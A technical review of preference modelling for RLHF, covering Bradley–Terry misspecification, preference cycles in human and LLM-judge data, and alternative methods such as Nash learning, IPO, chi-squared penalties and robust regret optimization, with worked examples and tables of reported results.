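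Arena scores a model across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that reward models have the same problem. If they do, comparing two samples from the same policy would exaggerate reward gaps relative to comparing answers from different models. Exaggerating the gaps by a factor of 1.37 would have the same effect on the trained policy as dividing the penalty weight λ by 1.37.

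### Cycles, real and apparent

There appears to be no reliable estimate of how often people's preferences among answers to one prompt form a cycle. Most datasets have only two answers per prompt, and a cycle requires at least three. Cleaning can also hide cycles. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large curated preference dataset, about 74% of pairs are fairly uncontroversial, and cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the rest. The cleaning procedure corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model, so the finished dataset would understate how common cycles are.

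Sampling noise produces apparent cycles even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Suppose a different annotator judges each pair, with one vote per pair:

| True win rates: a over b, b over c, a over c | Chance that the three votes form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% |
| 60%, 60%, 69% | 22% |
| 70%, 70%, 84% | 15% |
| 90%, 90%, 99% | 2% |

Taking majorities over more votes removes these false cycles only if the responses differ in quality. If all three are equally good, each majority is equally likely to go either way, and the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time however many people vote. Weak cycles also take many votes to confirm. A win rate of 55% is two standard errors above 50% only after 400 votes, and a cycle needs three such win rates.

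A more sensitive test compares how likely a cycle is in each direction. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds around the loop multiply to 1, so "a over b, b over c, c over a" is as likely as its reverse. In the half-decided, half-indifferent population, the two probabilities are 12.5% and 6.7%, so the test would detect that the model is wrong even though the majority preferences form no cycle. However, the test requires many independent votes on the same three responses, which preference datasets rarely contain.

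We can't derive the rate of majority cycles in real preference data from theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses the probability of a cycle when annotators rank the responses at random. With three annotators and three responses, uniformly random rankings produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time. But real annotators share many tastes, and the probability of a cycle depends on how much they share.

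AI judges are easier to study because they can compare every pair. They also matter directly because developers use them to label preference data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions, asking each judge three times and taking the majority. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and averaged over both orders of presenting the answers.

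| Judge | Cycle rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

All five judges are old models, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Noise alone could also produce rates this high. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three answers came from models of similar quality, as we would expect if near-ties cause the cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

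Close calls are common partly because judges rarely declare a tie. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four open models compared pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well and declared a tie only 2.4% to 7.3% of the time. When the models scored each answer separately, they gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

Some errors are systematic, however, so asking the same judge again would not average them out. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. A judge may also switch between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that pooling a model's judgments can then produce a cycle, as pooling three annotators'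 rankings did in the Condorcet example.

### Does a model that allows cycles predict better?

If cycles were common, a model that can represent them should predict new comparisons better than Bradley–Terry does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose such a model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest version there are two numbers, and the log-odds that (a, b) beats (c, d) are

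a·d − b·c.

If the second number is always 1, this reduces to a − c, the Bradley–Terry model. Three points spaced evenly on a circle around the origin form a cycle, and a radius of 1.59 reproduces the 90% cycle. On a dataset built to contain cycles, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing. The model also consistently beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

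The two-number version cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, so *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic term. On RewardBench 2, the combined model improved on both Bradley–Terry and the purely cyclic model, by 1.23% when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it.

This gain is weak evidence that human preferences contain cycles. RewardBench 2 checks whether a model scores a preferred response above rejected ones, and a single reward could reproduce all of those labels, so the improvement must come from something else, such as a more flexible model or easier training. The paper's cyclic test data don't show that human preferences contain cycles either, because its authors constructed them from ratings. On real human votes from Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that models allowing cycles gained almost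 nothing on held-out data. Their own correction to Bradley–Terry, which adds four to six parameters, predicted held-out votes better than Bradley–Terry did, mostly because it modelled ties.

### Persuading people to choose as the model assumes

A developer could try to change how people choose instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, collecting rewards and incurring penalties. Participants learned the rewards and then compared short paths. The researchers tried to get them to prefer either the path with the higher total reward, which is how people are usually assumed to choose, or the path with better decisions, which is the alternative assumption from Knox and colleagues.

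In one experiment, participants saw each path's total reward or a score for its decisions. In others, they learned to calculate the relevant number themselves, and some then had to do so in a different game. The mildest intervention only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched an error-free version of each model, first for a control group and then for the intervention group.

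| Intervention | Total-reward model | Decision-quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Before any teaching or rewording, the usual assumption matched only about 50–60% of people's choices. Teaching brought their choices much closer to it, and rewording the question brought them about ten points closer. The decision-quality model matched people's natural choices better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Teaching that model did not carry over to a new game. Fatigue may be the reason, since participants who learned it reported more difficulty focusing. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had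 only nine or ten.

Better agreement with the model did not always give a better reward. After people learned to compare total rewards, the fitted reward often still led to poor behaviour, apparently because the data lacked comparisons between paths that ended early and paths that didn't. Without such comparisons, the data can't determine the constant added to each step's reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

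The study tests which quantity people compare. It does not test whether their choices follow the logistic curve or form cycles. The two assumptions largely coincide for a language model that gives a single response, so these percentages do not measure misspecification in ordinary chatbot data.

### How well the comparisons pin down the reward

Even a correct model needs comparisons that link the responses to one another. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity. Take two candidate rewards, f and g, and compute

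(mean squared difference between their reward gaps on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g on the test responses).

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is near zero, two rewards can agree on almost every comparison in the dataset and still disagree on the test.

Suppose 1% of comparisons are between responses b and c, and the rest are between a and b or between c and d. If two rewards differ only by an extra point for c and d, they give different reward gaps only in the comparisons between b and c. If all four responses are equally common in the test, the difference between the two rewards has variance 0.25, so connectivity is at most 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Comparing all six pairs equally often would raise it to 2.67. The bound on the squared error of the fitted gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is at least 67 times larger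 with the poorly linked data.

Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four datasets. All the models used fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Learned reward margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
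| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, which consists of online forum posts, had the highest connectivity and had higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasize safety. UltraFeedback had the largest margins and the highest accuracy, but the test prompts and responses also came from UltraFeedback, which gave it an advantage. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet was slightly more accurate.

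The test labels came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives each response a single score, so they could not contain cycles or disagreement between people. The 82.2% accuracy therefore measures agreement with another reward model and is weak evidence about misspecification. Pukdee and colleagues note that one could test for misspecification directly by checking whether winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, but that this may be difficult for data as complex as text.

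### Why β is hard to measure

None of the measurements above determines β, the log-odds that someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. The Arena multipliers are ratios between kinds of pairs, and multiplying every k by the same number while dividing every score by it would leave the predictions unchanged. Learned reward margins can't be used to estimate β either, because a flexible model trained on one label per pair can make its margins almost arbitrarily large.

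Disagreement rates are no more informative, because the same rate can fit very different values of β. Suppose two randomly chosen annotators disagree about a pair of answers 32% of the time. This could happen if everyone assigns the two answers the same utilities, which differ by half a unit, and picks the better answer 80% of the time. Then β is 2.8, and the distortion that no method can avoid in the worst case is about 1.6. The same rate also results if 80% of people always pick one answer and 20% always pick the other, in which case β and the worst-case distortion are both effectively infinite.

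Repeated fresh judgements by the same person would distinguish these cases, but a large β would still be hard to estimate, because at β = 10 an annotator would choose the worst response over the best only about once in 22,000 comparisons. The upper bound for a policy that can move freely rises from 1.17 at β = 1 to 25 at β = 10, so without an estimate of β we don't know which bound applies to a given group of annotators. Even with an estimate, the bound would describe the worst-case population and sampling scheme, and no dataset yet shows how close real annotation comes to either.

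## Methods whose guarantees do not need a correct Bradley–Terry model

A developer who knows neither β nor how often preferences form cycles may want a method whose guarantee holds regardless of both. Some methods drop the assumption that a single reward explains the comparisons. Others keep the reward and limit the harm from errors in it, though several of these protect only against errors from having too few comparisons.

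### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts how often annotators prefer the first. It can represent any set of win rates, including a cycle. The developer then looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π'),

where P(π beats π') is the win rate when each policy gives one response, and both policies must be allowed. This is a game between two players who choose policies. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than half the wins, and the minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee half. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no allowed rival beats more than half the time.

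In the 90% cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Let a policy give these responses with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are

- 1/2 + 0.4·(c − b) against a rival that always answers A,
- 1/2 + 0.4·(a − c) against one that always answers B,
- 1/2 + 0.4·(b − a) against one that always answers C.

All of these are at least one half only if c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so all three probabilities must be one third. This calculation doesn't depend on how often annotators saw each pair. With the 8:1:1 sampling used earlier, fully optimized RLHF always answers A and loses to C 90% of the time.

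Munos and colleagues also show that RLHF can switch abruptly between responses. In their example, each of three groups has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first group is 32.3% of the population and the others are 33.8% each, fully optimized RLHF with uniform sampling always gives response 1. If the first group grows to 34.3% and the others shrink to 32.8% each, it always gives response 2. The Nash policy's probabilities for responses 1, 2 and 3 barely change, from 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% to 32.8%, 32.8% and 34.3%. The Nash policy is stable here because the preferences form a cycle. With only two responses and no penalty, it also switches completely when the majority changes sides.

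With a KL penalty, each player pays λ per nat of distance from π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is then unique. Each player's policy must be the best reply to an identical policy, so it satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(P(y beats π)/λ) / Z.

This is the RLHF formula with a win rate in place of the reward. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, a unanimous preference no longer overrides the penalty.

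The policy appears on both sides of this formula, so the developer has to compute it iteratively. At each step, Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, mixes the current policy with π_ref, then shifts probability towards responses that beat the mixture's. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). This bound falls below 0.01 after about 800 steps at λ = 1 and 80,000 at λ = 0.1. The proof assumes that the algorithm computes a separate, exact probability for every response, which a language model only approximates.

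Nash learning and RLHF can differ even when Bradley–Terry holds. In the earlier example with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2 and a restricted set of policies, the policy with the highest expected reward narrowly lost to another allowed policy. Its expected reward was high because it occasionally gave excellent answers, but an excellent answer adds at most one win per comparison, however large its reward. If Bradley–Terry holds and any policy is allowed, the two methods agree, because the response with the highest reward beats all the others.

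### Why sampling and the KL budget do not affect its distortion

The guarantee about win rates does not depend on a model of how people choose. Gölz and colleagues derive a guarantee about average utility from it by again assuming their mixed population, where every annotator follows Bradley–Terry but utilities differ between annotators.

Let π_N be the Nash policy under some KL cap and π* the policy with the highest average utility under the same cap. Since π* is an allowed rival, π_N wins at least half its comparisons with it. The linearization lemma, with t = β/4 and s = σ(β) − 1/2 as before, then gives

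0 ≤ P(π_N beats π*) − 1/2 ≤ t·AvgUtil(π_N) − s·AvgUtil(π*).

Rearranging,

AvgUtil(π*) ≤ ρ·AvgUtil(π_N), where ρ = t/s.

This equals the earlier floor, 2.53 at β = 5, which no method can beat when each annotator makes one comparison. The proof compares π_N with π* directly, so it uses the lemma only once and does not involve the comparison distribution μ. It uses the KL cap only to ensure that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, so a cap on the chi-squared divergence would work equally well. With a penalty instead of a cap, the benchmark becomes the best policy that is no further from π_ref than the policy the method returns.

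In the earlier population where RLHF had a distortion of 2.5, response a narrowly beats b and easily beats c, so the Nash policy always gives a, the best response. In the example where a KL cap led to a distortion of 500, annotators preferred a to b 73% of the time in direct comparisons, and Nash learning would again choose correctly.

A better worst case does not mean a better result in every population, though. Consider this one at β = 10:

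| Share of annotators | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

The Nash policy always answers X, because X beats Y 52.4% of the time and Z 55.3% of the time. With uniform sampling, RLHF always answers Y, which loses narrowly to X but beats Z 99.6% of the time. RLHF gets the highest average utility available here, and Nash learning gets about two-thirds of it.

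### What Nash learning requires

The preference model has to be accurate for every pair of responses that allowed policies might give. If each predicted win rate is within η of the truth, the resulting policy wins at least 1/2 − η of the time against any allowed rival. Putting this into the proof gives

AvgUtil(π_N) ≥ AvgUtil(π*)/ρ − η/t.

At β = 5, an error of 5 percentage points lowers the guarantee by only 0.04. In RLHF, a small error in an extreme win rate can become a large error in the reward. Nash learning avoids this because it uses the win rates directly.

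Such accuracy is hard to reach on pairs of responses that are rare in the data. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model may depend on μ unless data are unlimited and the model can represent any win rates. The finite-sample guarantee of Gölz and colleagues includes an error that grows as 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the probability of the rarest response in the data. In the example with a distortion of 500, a and b each had probability 0.00001 under μ, so annotators would compare them directly about once in five billion comparisons. It would take roughly 75 billion comparisons in total for a's lead over b to reach two standard errors. A preference model trained on fewer would have to generalize from other responses, as a reward model does.

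The equilibrium may also be random. When preferences form a cycle, people who ask the same question get different answers, and each time most annotators would have preferred some other answer. Any method that guarantees not losing to a rival must randomize in this case, because each response in the cycle loses to another. Without a cycle, the Nash policy can ignore a large minority. In the college-application example, it would never mention the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer other content. Gölz and colleagues also call high average utility, which the Nash policy protects, necessary but not sufficient when people disagree.

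Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on text summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. One version beat their RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, while another, trained only to beat the starting model, won 14.8%. They caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two methods used different learned models and they did not tune the settings carefully.

### IPO

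IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, also optimizes win rates, but against a fixed opponent. It maximizes

E[p(y beats y')] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π and y' from μ. The first term is the policy's average Borda score, so the best policy is π_ref(y)·exp(Borda(y)/λ)/Z. Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

If there are only two responses and A beats B with probability p, IPO multiplies the odds of A by exp((p − 1/2)/λ). In the earlier example, the true win rate is 80%, but all five annotators in the sample choose A. At λ = 1, IPO's factor is 1.35 with the true win rate and 1.65 with the sample, while the Bradley–Terry factors are 4 and infinity. The drawback is that IPO hardly distinguishes a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one.

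IPO's objective makes sense for any set of win rates, so it addresses part of the misspecification problem. Its distortion in the mixed population is at most ρ² if μ = π_ref. But IPO ranks responses by Borda score, so it chooses E in the example with D, E and F, and A in the cycle with 8:1:1 sampling. Munos and colleagues note that a version of IPO that keeps collecting new comparisons approximates a Nash equilibrium, because the opponent then changes along with the policy.

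IPO also protects less against scarce data than the five-annotator example suggests. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) group IPO with techniques that sometimes work in practice but cannot provably prevent overoptimization.

### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty keeps the learned reward r̂ but charges more than a KL penalty for making rare responses common. We saw earlier that a policy's average reward error is at most √C(π)·ε, where C(π) is its mean squared density ratio to μ and ε is the root-mean-square error on the data. For any λ > 0,

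√C(π)·ε ≤ λ·C(π) + ε²/(4λ).

A developer who maximizes E[r̂(y)] − λ·C(π) therefore subtracts an upper limit on the error, up to a constant. For any policy π* chosen for comparison, setting λ = ε/(2√C(π*)) gives

regret ≤ 2·√C(π*)·ε.

Only the coverage of π* matters now, whereas the bound for plain maximization also contained √C(π̂). But setting λ this way requires knowing C(π*). If C(π*) is unknown, λ = ε/2 still guarantees regret of at most (C(π*) + 1)·ε, a worse bound when coverage is poor.

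The choice of penalty can greatly affect the true reward. In the earlier example with a plain, a good and an overrated response, the true reward peaked at about 0.86 with a KL penalty, because the policy came to favor the overrated response before it had stopped giving the plain one. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy's density ratios rise linearly with r̂ rather than exponentially. At λ = 0.25, this policy never gives the plain response and gives the overrated one only 0.06% of the time, for a true reward of 0.998.

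The penalty helps much less when the fit is wrong about common responses. For D, E and F with uniform sampling, it raises the peak average utility from 3.87 to 4.18, but stronger optimization still lowers average utility to 2.80 because the fit ranks E above D. The inequality above covers such errors if ε includes them, but more comparisons will not reduce that part of ε, and its size cannot be determined from the comparisons alone.

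Chi-squared preference optimization, a 2024 variant of DPO, builds a penalty of this kind into the training loss. According to Barla and colleagues, its guarantee requires the compared responses to come from π_ref. Its error bound shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, but that rate assumes annotators follow Bradley–Terry.

### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic method prefers a response with a slightly lower estimated reward if that estimate is much more certain. Barla and colleagues get the uncertainty from an ensemble. They split the comparisons into several parts and train a cautious version of DPO on each. After putting the models on a common scale, they give each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any model assigns it, so a response gets a high probability only if all the models favour it.

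Their guarantee covers a finite set of prompts and responses and, up to logarithmic factors, has the form

regret ≤ constant·√(C(π*)·e^R·(number of prompts)·(number of responses)² / n),

where R is the largest possible reward and regret includes the KL penalty. Only π* needs good coverage, and the developer doesn't have to know how someone else generated the responses in the dataset. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come partly from proprietary models. The factor e^R makes the bound weak when preferences are strong. The theory also calls for many models, 43 for a single prompt with 100 responses and a 5% chance of failure, though the experiments used only a few.

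On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell, while the ensemble's levelled off. At their best points, the ensemble won 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and chi-squared preference optimization won 70.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they won 87.2% and 82.8%. The ensemble generates text more slowly because it has to run every model, and it doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further.

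None of this protects against misspecification. The proof assumes the annotators follow Bradley–Terry with some true reward. If they don't, all the models in the ensemble approach the same wrong reward as the data grow, so their disagreement vanishes. For D, E and F, every model would eventually rank E first.

### Guarding against regret over nearby rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow the learned reward to be wrong by a chosen amount δ on each prompt. Their objective is

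min over π of max over r of [highest E[r(y)] of any policy − E[r(y)] under π],

where r ranges over all rewards whose absolute differences from r̂, added up over the responses, are at most δ. The developer wants the policy whose regret would be smallest if the worst of these rewards turned out to be the true one.

For a fixed policy, the worst case spends the whole of δ on raising the reward of one response, and the resulting regret is

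δ + max over y of (r̂(y) − δ·π(y)) − E[r̂(y)] under π.

The best policy moves probability towards responses that it gives too rarely for their learned reward, until the leading responses have the same value of r̂(y) − δ·π(y). If δ is smaller than the gap between the top two learned rewards, the policy always gives the top response. As δ grows, the policy spreads its probability more evenly and approaches the uniform distribution.

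The fitted rewards for D, E and F were 1.51, 2.00 and 0. With δ = 1, the policy gives E 74.5% of the time and D 25.5%, which raises average utility from 2.80 to 3.62. Average utility peaks at 4.18 when δ = 3.51, the same peak as with the chi-squared penalty, and declines for larger δ. A more familiar robust method maximizes the worst-case reward instead of minimizing the worst-case regret. With δ = 1, it would choose D and E equally often, for an average utility of 4.40. It does better here because it ignores the fitted order of D and E, which is wrong. Ignoring the order of the top two responses lowers average utility when the fit has ranked them correctly.

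This method can address misspecification because it permits rewards that contradict the comparisons. In the population of Gölz and colleagues, every win rate is 1/2, so the learned rewards are all equal, but one hidden response has an average utility 0.21 higher than the others. At β = 5, this difference is 1.06 in the reward's units, so a δ of 1.06 is large enough to allow for it. The method then chooses uniformly among the m responses, with a worst-case regret of 0.21·(1 − 1/m) in units of utility. That matches the best guarantee found earlier by considering all populations consistent with the data. However, the developer has to supply δ and could not tell from this population's comparisons that it should be above zero.

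Because δ bounds the reward error summed over all responses, it can be very large for language models. If the learned reward is off by 0.01 on each of a million responses, δ must be at least 10,000. The permitted rewards then include ones that are wrong by 10,000 on a single response. If the learned rewards differ by only a few points, no policy can guarantee a regret much below 10,000, although errors of 0.01 can cause a regret of at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm instead samples a group of responses, rescales δ to the size of the group, and adds a bonus to responses with a high learned reward and a low probability. It also raises δ as the policy moves away from π_ref. With these changes, the exact guarantee no longer applies.

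Wang and colleagues evaluated their method with a "gold" reward model. Its score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for proximal policy optimization and 1.27 for GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The method based on worst-case reward reached 0.79. A single gold score cannot represent annotators who disagree, so this experiment doesn't test their method on the mixed populations considered here.

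### Reweighting the comparison loss

The Bradley–Terry fit is a compromise between pairs that depends on how often each pair occurs, so a developer can change it by giving some comparisons more weight. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found weights that give the fit two properties from voting theory. Pareto optimality means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the fit ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the fit returns that ranking.

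The majorities agree with the order D, E, F, so a fit with the second property would rank D first, and full optimization would give an average utility of 6 instead of 2.8. Whenever a ranking agrees with the majorities, its top response beats every other at least half the time. The linearization lemma then limits the distortion to ρ for a policy that can move freely, as in Nash learning. This argument fails under a KL cap, because the gaps between rewards then matter as well as their order.

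Weights can also correct for a mismatch between the data and the reference policy. With unlimited data, multiplying each comparison's loss by π_ref(y)·π_ref(y')/(μ(y)·μ(y')) gives the same fit as drawing both responses from π_ref. In the example with a distortion of 500, the fit would rank a above b. But each comparison of a with b would get a weight of about 2.5 billion, so the result would depend on a few votes. Collecting new comparisons from π_ref would be far cheaper.

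A reweighted fit still returns one reward per response, so it cannot represent a cycle. Giving the three pairs of the 90% cycle equal weight produces three equal rewards, which favour none of the responses. With only two responses, reweighting changes nothing, because the fit already matches the single win rate.

### A Markov chain of preferred responses

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, start with a response x from the reference policy and repeatedly replace it with one that people tend to prefer. The next response is y with probability proportional to

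π_ref(y)·exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger the more annotators prefer y to x. The final policy is the distribution that these replacements eventually settle into. One choice for U is the log-odds that y beats x, divided by λ. If Bradley–Terry holds, U is then (r(y) − r(x))/λ, the r(x) term cancels, and the chain reaches the RLHF policy in one step.

The chain always converges to a single distribution, whatever the preferences, as long as U is bounded. Let D be the smallest worst-case error in approximating U by a sum g(x) + f(y). Each step multiplies the distance to the final distribution by at most the smaller of 1 − e^(−2D) and D. In the 90% cycle with λ = 1, if U is the log-odds, D is log 9 and this factor is 80/81, so the guaranteed convergence is very slow. If U is the win rate minus 1/2, D is 0.4 and the distance shrinks by at least 60% per step. With a uniform reference policy,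 the chain gives each response in the cycle one third of the time, as Nash learning does.

Koriyama and Liang prove that when D is small and the same U defines both methods, the chain and penalized Nash learning agree closely, and two steps capture most of the correction for cycles. They question whether preparing for the most damaging rival, as Nash learning does, is always the best goal. Nash learning algorithms also typically have to sample from a mixture of two policies in each round. The chain needs only one component that proposes a better response given the current one, and users could keep applying it until they are satisfied.

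They illustrate this with the three annotators whose rankings form a cycle. An annotator who keeps sampling from the uniform Nash policy needs three draws on average to get their favourite response. If each new response is the one the majority prefers to the last, they need two on average. But drawing the three responses in random order without repeats also takes two on average, so the example doesn't show a benefit from using the preferences.

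The chain can converge to a poor distribution. One example is the 90% cycle with a fourth response that beats each of the others 51% of the time. Nash learning without a penalty always gives this fourth response. With log-odds, λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, penalized Nash learning gives it 25.8% of the time, slightly more than the reference policy's 25%, and the chain gives it only 11% of the time. From any response in the cycle, the chain usually moves to the one that beats it 90% of the time and rarely to the fourth. Koriyama and Liang offer no bound on distortion or regret that would rule out larger losses.

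### The methods compared

The last column gives each method's answer for the 90% cycle with 8:1:1 sampling, a uniform reference policy, unlimited data and a weak penalty.

| Method | Guarantee and its main assumption | Addresses misspecification? | Main cost | Answer in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | No allowed rival wins more than half the time, given accurate win rates; distortion at most ρ in a mixed population | Yes | Accurate win rates for all plausible pairs | One third each |
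| IPO | Distortion at most ρ² in a mixed population, if μ = π_ref | Partly; it still ranks by Borda score | Weak response to strong preferences | A |
| Chi-squared penalty | Regret at most 2·√C(π*)·ε, given the reward error ε | Only if ε includes the misfit | Needs known coverage for the best bound | A |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Regret falls as 1/√n, if Bradley–Terry holds | No | Several models and slower generation | A |
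| Robust regret | Smallest worst-case regret, if the true reward is within δ of the learned one | Yes, if δ is large enough | δ has to come from outside the comparisons | A if δ is below 0.78, otherwise a mixture |
| Reweighted loss | Follows the majority ranking, if a consistent one exists | Partly; it cannot represent cycles | Suitable weights, which can be extreme | One third each with equal pair weights |
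| Markov chain | Converges to one distribution, if U is bounded | Yes, but with no bound on utility | A model that proposes improved responses | One third each |
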